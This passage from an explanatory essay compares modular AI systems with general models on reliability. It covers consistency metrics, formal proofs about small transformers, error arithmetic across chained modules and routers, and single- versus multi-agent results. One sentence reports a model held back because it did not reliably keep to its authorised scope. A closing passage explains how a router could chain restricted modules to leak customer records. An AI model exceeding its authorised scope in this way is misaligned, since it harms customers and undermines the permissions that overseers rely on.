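where p is the share of runs that succeed on a task. Suppose two systems each complete 80% of refund requests. One always succeeds on the same 80 requests out of 100 and always fails on the other 20, so it scores 1. The other succeeds in four runs out of five on every request, so it scores 0.6², or 0.36. Once developers have found the 20 requests that the first system can't handle, they can send similar ones to a person. The second system could fail on anything.

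The researchers tested 15 general models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on web research and simulated airline customer service. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and hardly at all in research, although accuracy rose a good deal. Most models coped well with deliberate faults in their tools, but many did worse when the researchers reworded a request. Newer models gave more realistic estimates of their own success rates, but on the research tasks they were no better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Newer models also broke fewer rules in customer service, where the most common violation was still charging or refunding the wrong amount.

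Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem and so vary more from run to run. The result is mildly encouraging for small modules, but the small models tested were general-purpose, and a system can be consistently wrong.

General models can now complete long tasks, though much less dependably than short ones. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, reported in May 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview completes half of all tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute (June 2026), its success rate is 80% on tasks that take about three hours. If failures were spread evenly over working time, that would extrapolate to a 99% success rate on tasks of only eight minutes. Staying within the task is a separate problem. Reuters reported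 in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model did not reliably keep to its authorised scope in internal tests.

### What a narrow task makes possible

Developers can sometimes test a narrow module on every input it will ever receive. When there are too many inputs for that, they can still use random tests to estimate an upper limit on its failure rate. A module that fails on 0.1% of requests has only a 5% chance of passing 3,000 random tests, so a module that passes them all probably fails on less than 0.1%. This holds only if future requests resemble the test requests. Developers could draw tests for a refund module from last year's requests, but no set of tests represents everything people might ask a general model.

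Faults are also easier to trace in an assembly. Developers can record what each module passes to the next and look for the first wrong value. If the module that produced it is readable, they can find out why it was wrong, as Gao and colleagues did with the bracket-counting circuit in their sparse model. With an unreadable specialist, they can tell only where the fault occurred.

The last advantage is that a module can't misuse an ability it doesn't have. For example, a program that only compares dates and amounts can't write malicious code. But a module extracted from a general model may keep more than its developers intended, as happened with CORTEX and with some of the networks that Michaud and colleagues pruned.

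Developers can also restrict a general model by withholding permissions. A model without access to the address database can't change an address, even if it knows how. Modules have a clearer advantage when a job requires a broad permission. A general model that is allowed to run its own code to analyse spreadsheets could use that permission for many other things, while a module that only adds up columns could not.

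### What a proof adds

Tests leave some doubt about every input that nobody tried. A formal proof can remove that doubt, which is why Tegmark and Omohundro wanted to run extracted code only if it came with a proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to prove how accurate a neural network is without first turning it into code.

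The researchers trained 151 transformers, each with one layer, a single attention head, no MLP, and vectors of 32 numbers. Each transformer reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest, with an average accuracy of 99.92%. The head's attention to a number rises about 3.4-fold whenever the number goes up by one, so the head mostly attends to the largest number and copies it to the output.

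There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. A computer can run the model on all of them, which proves its exact accuracy, but each extra number in the list would multiply the work by 64. A compact proof uses an explanation of the model to skip most of the checking. One such proof checks only lists with at most three different numbers. To show that the model is right about 12, 40, 7, 25, it checks lists made up of 40, 25 and 12, and lists made up of 40, 25 and 7, all with 25 at the end. Gross and colleagues prove that if a transformer of this design gets all of these right, it must also get the original list right.

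| Method of proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every list | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use more of the explanation to skip further cases | 70.2% | 2 million |

(The guarantees are averages over the 151 models.)

The models are equally accurate in every row. The guarantee weakens because a proof must use the worst case for anything it doesn't calculate. Suppose one part of a network adds 5 for even numbers and subtracts 5 for odd ones, while another part does the reverse. Their sum is always 0, but a proof that bounds each part separately must allow for a total of −10. Handling some of these shared dependencies together raised the guarantee in the last row from 34.9% to 70.2%.

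Small unexplained errors in different parts of a model cause the same problem on a larger scale. When Gross and colleagues simplified three of the head's matrices separately, the worst possible combination of the errors was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that why such errors don't add up often has no short explanation. Adversarial ablation of a decomposed model has a similar problem.

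A proof can also show that an explanation is incomplete. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studied networks with one hidden layer that combine two rearrangements of five objects. Other researchers had published two conflicting accounts of how such networks work, and neither led to a useful guarantee of accuracy. Wu and colleagues found structure missing from both accounts. Their proof took a third of the time needed to try every input, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. For the rest, the explanation may be incomplete or the proof may underestimate their accuracy.

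People wrote these proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes a way to automate them with a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that covers many layers at once. The method calculates how far the crosscoder's account could be from the real activations after each layer:

error after a layer ≤ K × (error before it) + (new error)

Here K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. If K is 2 in every layer, an error of 0.01 could grow to about 10 after ten layers, even if those layers add no new errors. In a model with 33 million parameters trained on children's stories, the method gave meaningful bounds within a single MLP layer but none for the whole model. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) likewise reports that methods for proving properties of circuits still work only on small models.

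### A proof about one circuit

A developer who wants a module needs a guarantee only for that module. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) proves several properties of a circuit in a model the size of GPT-2. The circuit chooses whether to close a quotation with a single or a double quotation mark.

Somani first looked for small circuits inside the trained model and tested them on new prompts. One circuit, which chose between square and curly closing brackets, was right on all the prompts used to find it but wrong on 9 of 256 new ones (3.5%). A search with twice as many prompts found a circuit that made one mistake on another 256 new prompts. The next circuit was right on all 512 new prompts, but only because it kept all 144 of the model's attention heads. The circuit for quotation marks did better, but it eventually failed on one new prompt out of 512.

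Somani therefore built a circuit instead of extracting one. After removing the steps that rescale the model's vectors, Somani replaced one head's attention pattern with a short program and adjusted only that head's weights. The finished circuit has three connections. Somani used a solver, a program that checks mathematical statements, to confirm that the circuit makes the right choice on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list. The choice also stays the same if every entry in the final vector changes by up to 0.01. Running the prompts would have established the first result but not the second, which covers infinitely many small changes.

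The guarantee applies only to the rebuilt circuit, not the original one, and only to prompts on the list. Somani reports a prompt outside the list on which the circuit fails. The original model also had a backup route, since it still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts when the two attention heads first selected for the circuit were switched off. A module that copies only one of the two routes might be less robust than the model it came from.

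### The arithmetic of assembly

Modules that work well separately can still make an unreliable system. Suppose a task passes through ten modules, each right 99% of the time, and a mistake by any of them spoils the result. If the errors are independent, the chain succeeds 0.99¹⁰ = 90.4% of the time. If a router must also choose the modules, and chooses correctly for 97% of tasks, the success rate falls to 87.7%.

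Checking the results helps considerably. Suppose that a check catches 90% of each module's errors, never rejects a correct answer, and gives the module one more attempt. A module now fails only if the check misses its error or the second attempt is also wrong:

0.01 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.00109

The ten modules together then succeed 98.9% of the time, but including the router lowers this to 95.9%. Most of the remaining failures come from the router, because nothing checks its choices.

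| System | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ten modules | 90.4% |
| Ten modules and a router | 87.7% |
| With a check and one independent retry | 95.9% |
| With a check that misses many of the same things as the modules | 91.8% |
| With a retry that always repeats the mistake | 87.7% |

The last row is realistic for modules made of ordinary code, which return the same answer every time. Rerunning them is useless, so the system has to pass the task to a general model or a person.

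The fourth row uses a formula from Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*. The share of errors that a check really catches is

q · (1 − ρ)

where q is the share it would catch if its mistakes had nothing to do with the module's, and ρ measures how closely the two depend on each other. With q = 0.9 and ρ = 0.5, the check catches only 45% of errors.

Modules from the same parent model are likely to share mistakes. If the general model misreads dates written in an unusual format, a module extracted from it may do the same, and so may a second module that checks the first. Ordinary code or a model of different origin would therefore be a better check. Shared mistakes are less of a problem within the chain. If all ten modules failed on the same 1% of tasks, the chain would succeed 99% of the time, compared with 90.4% if they failed independently.

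A general model also accumulates errors over ten steps. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it too completes 90.4% of tasks, but it doesn't need a router. To match a general model that completes 95% of whole tasks, ten unchecked modules behind the 97% router would each have to be right 99.8% of the time. Specialisation therefore has to improve accuracy at each step by enough to offset the router's errors.

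### Errors between modules

Two modules can each pass all their own tests and still fail when combined. Suppose a refund module outputs amounts in pence, and a payment module expects pounds. For a £40 refund, the first outputs 4,000 and the second pays out £4,000. Both modules meet their own specifications, so the 99% figures for single modules wouldn't include this failure.

Programmers prevent many such mistakes by stating the units and format of every value. This is harder with parts of a neural network, because they exchange vectors whose meaning nobody has fully described. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that neurons, attention heads and layers aren't natural boundaries. A builder who cuts along them may therefore separate components that depend on each other in undocumented ways.

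Errors in the connections between modules also add up. Ten modules in a fixed chain have nine handoffs. If each handoff loses or distorts something in 0.5% of tasks, the success rate of the checked system falls from 95.9% to 91.7%. If any module can pass work to any other, there are 90 possible connections to test.

Some tasks fit no module, such as a customer's request to exchange half an order and donate the rest. The safest response is to escalate, but the system must first detect that no module fits. A module with a precise definition of valid input can help by rejecting tasks outside it. A neural specialist without such a definition will usually answer anyway, and the answer may look normal. If the modules in the example rejected 90% of misrouted tasks, and a general model then handled those tasks as well as the right modules would have, the system's success rate would rise from 95.9%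 to 98.6%.

### One agent compared with several

Experiments with agents show how dividing up a task affects accuracy. They can't show the effect of extracted modules, because the agents are separate calls to one general model, each working on part of the task. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared a single agent with five multi-agent designs on questions that require several facts in sequence. Every system had the same total reasoning-token budget.

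| Design | Correct with 100 tokens | Correct with 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 29.0% | 39.0% |
| Agents in sequence | 36.4% | 37.6% |
| Agents on parallel subtasks | 32.2% | 34.2% |
| Agents with different roles | 36.3% | 36.5% |
| Two agents that debate | 37.0% | 38.0% |
| Several answers and a judge | 28.0% | 31.0% |

(Averages over four models and two sets of questions.)

With 500 tokens, the single agent did slightly better on average than any other design. The larger differences with 100 tokens matter less, because no system can reason usefully with so few. Tran and Kiela conclude that the single agent came first or tied for first at every budget above 100 tokens. They count two designs as tied if their 95% confidence intervals overlap, which is a lenient standard. On one set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60.0% as a single agent and 66.0% in each of two multi-agent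 designs. But the single Gemini agents tended to stop reasoning well before they had used their budget, so the comparison may not have been equal.

Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to favour the single agent. An agent with the full context could write the same summary that another agent would have received, then answer from the summary alone. It can therefore do at least as well as the second agent if it uses its context perfectly. Real models don't use their context perfectly, and the multi-agent system did better when the researchers masked or replaced large parts of the context.

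Anchan and Sen turn this into a calculation. In their model, each step has a cost that grows with the amount of text the agent has to read, and

success rate = e^(−total cost)

Anchan and Sen use the example of an agent that checks a ledger, one transaction per step. The instructions take up 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds 400, and each step has a cost of 0.002 plus 0.000005 per token. A fresh agent reads the instructions and a 300-token summary instead of the whole history, but each handoff adds a cost of 0.02. The results below follow from these numbers, which Anchan and Sen chose as plausible.

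| Transactions | One agent throughout | A fresh agent for each transaction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 75% |
| 22 | 52% | 52% |
| 50 | 6% | 22% |

Handoffs do more harm than a long context until the ledger reaches about 22 transactions, after which the long context does more harm. Anchan and Sen also tested the theory on a real ledger task, using a fresh agent for every five transactions. They measured the effects of long contexts and handoffs separately, and predicted from these that dividing the work would raise the success rate beyond ten transactions. The divided system did succeed more often at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, with success rates within nine percentage points of the predictions. But they tested only one model on one task, and did not test ledgers of close to ten transactions, where they predicted the crossover.

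Dividing a task well can greatly improve results. Anchan and Sen cite a study in which a single model that answered several times and took the most common answer beat six automatically designed multi-agent systems on nearly every test, often at less than a tenth of the cost. But GPT-5's score on one task that required a lot of context rose from 57.0 to 96.5 when an expert divided up the task.

They also cite an experiment in which Meyerson and colleagues completed a puzzle of a million steps without an error. A fresh agent saw only what it needed for one step, and the system repeated the step until one answer was k votes ahead. For a step with two possible answers, the chance of choosing the wrong one is

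(1 − p)ᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

where p is the chance that a single vote is right. With p = 0.99 and k = 3, that is about one error in a million steps, so the whole puzzle would succeed only 36% of the time. With k = 4, it would succeed 99% of the time. This requires independent votes. If the model regularly misreads one position in the puzzle, more votes will only confirm the mistake.

These gains came from shorter contexts, well-chosen steps and repeated attempts, not from narrower models. A developer can get all three by calling one general model many times, so extracted modules would have to beat that arrangement, not just a single long conversation. The averages in Tran and Kiela's comparison combine familiar and unfamiliar questions, so they don't show whether dividing the work helps more with one kind. Extracted modules may be less reliable on unfamiliar inputs, since Somani's first bracket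 circuit made no mistakes on familiar prompts but 9 in 256 on new ones.

### A general model as router

People don't word their requests to suit a list of modules. "Can you sort out the thing I bought last week?" might be about a refund, a repair or a missing parcel, and routing it correctly takes a good understanding of language. A general model is an obvious choice of router, but it brings back some of the unreliability that the modules were meant to remove. If the router sends "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" to different modules, the system will be inconsistent even if every module is perfect.

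How much of the problem returns depends on what the router is allowed to decide. A router that can only choose one of ten modules or "none of these" has eleven possible outputs. Developers can record every choice, test the router on thousands of rewordings, and ask the user to confirm the choice when a mistake would be serious. The router can send a request to the wrong module, but it can't act on the request itself. But the range of possible requests is unlimited, so testing can't establish the router's limits as firmly as those of a narrow module.

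Most useful routers would have to do more than choose a module. If the router also fills in the amount of a refund, it can choose the right module and still enter £4,000 instead of £40. The refund module can reject amounts above the purchase price, but it can't detect a refund for two identical shirts when the customer wanted to return only one. A router that plans a sequence of steps is close to being a general agent again, with modules as its tools.

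Restricting each module doesn't fully restrict such a router either. One module may be able to read customer records but not send email, while another can send email but not read the records. A router that passes the first module's output to the second can still send a customer's records to a stranger, even though each module stays within its assigned task. Developers could allow only sequences of modules that they have approved in advance, but the system would then have to escalate any task that needs a sequence missing from the list.
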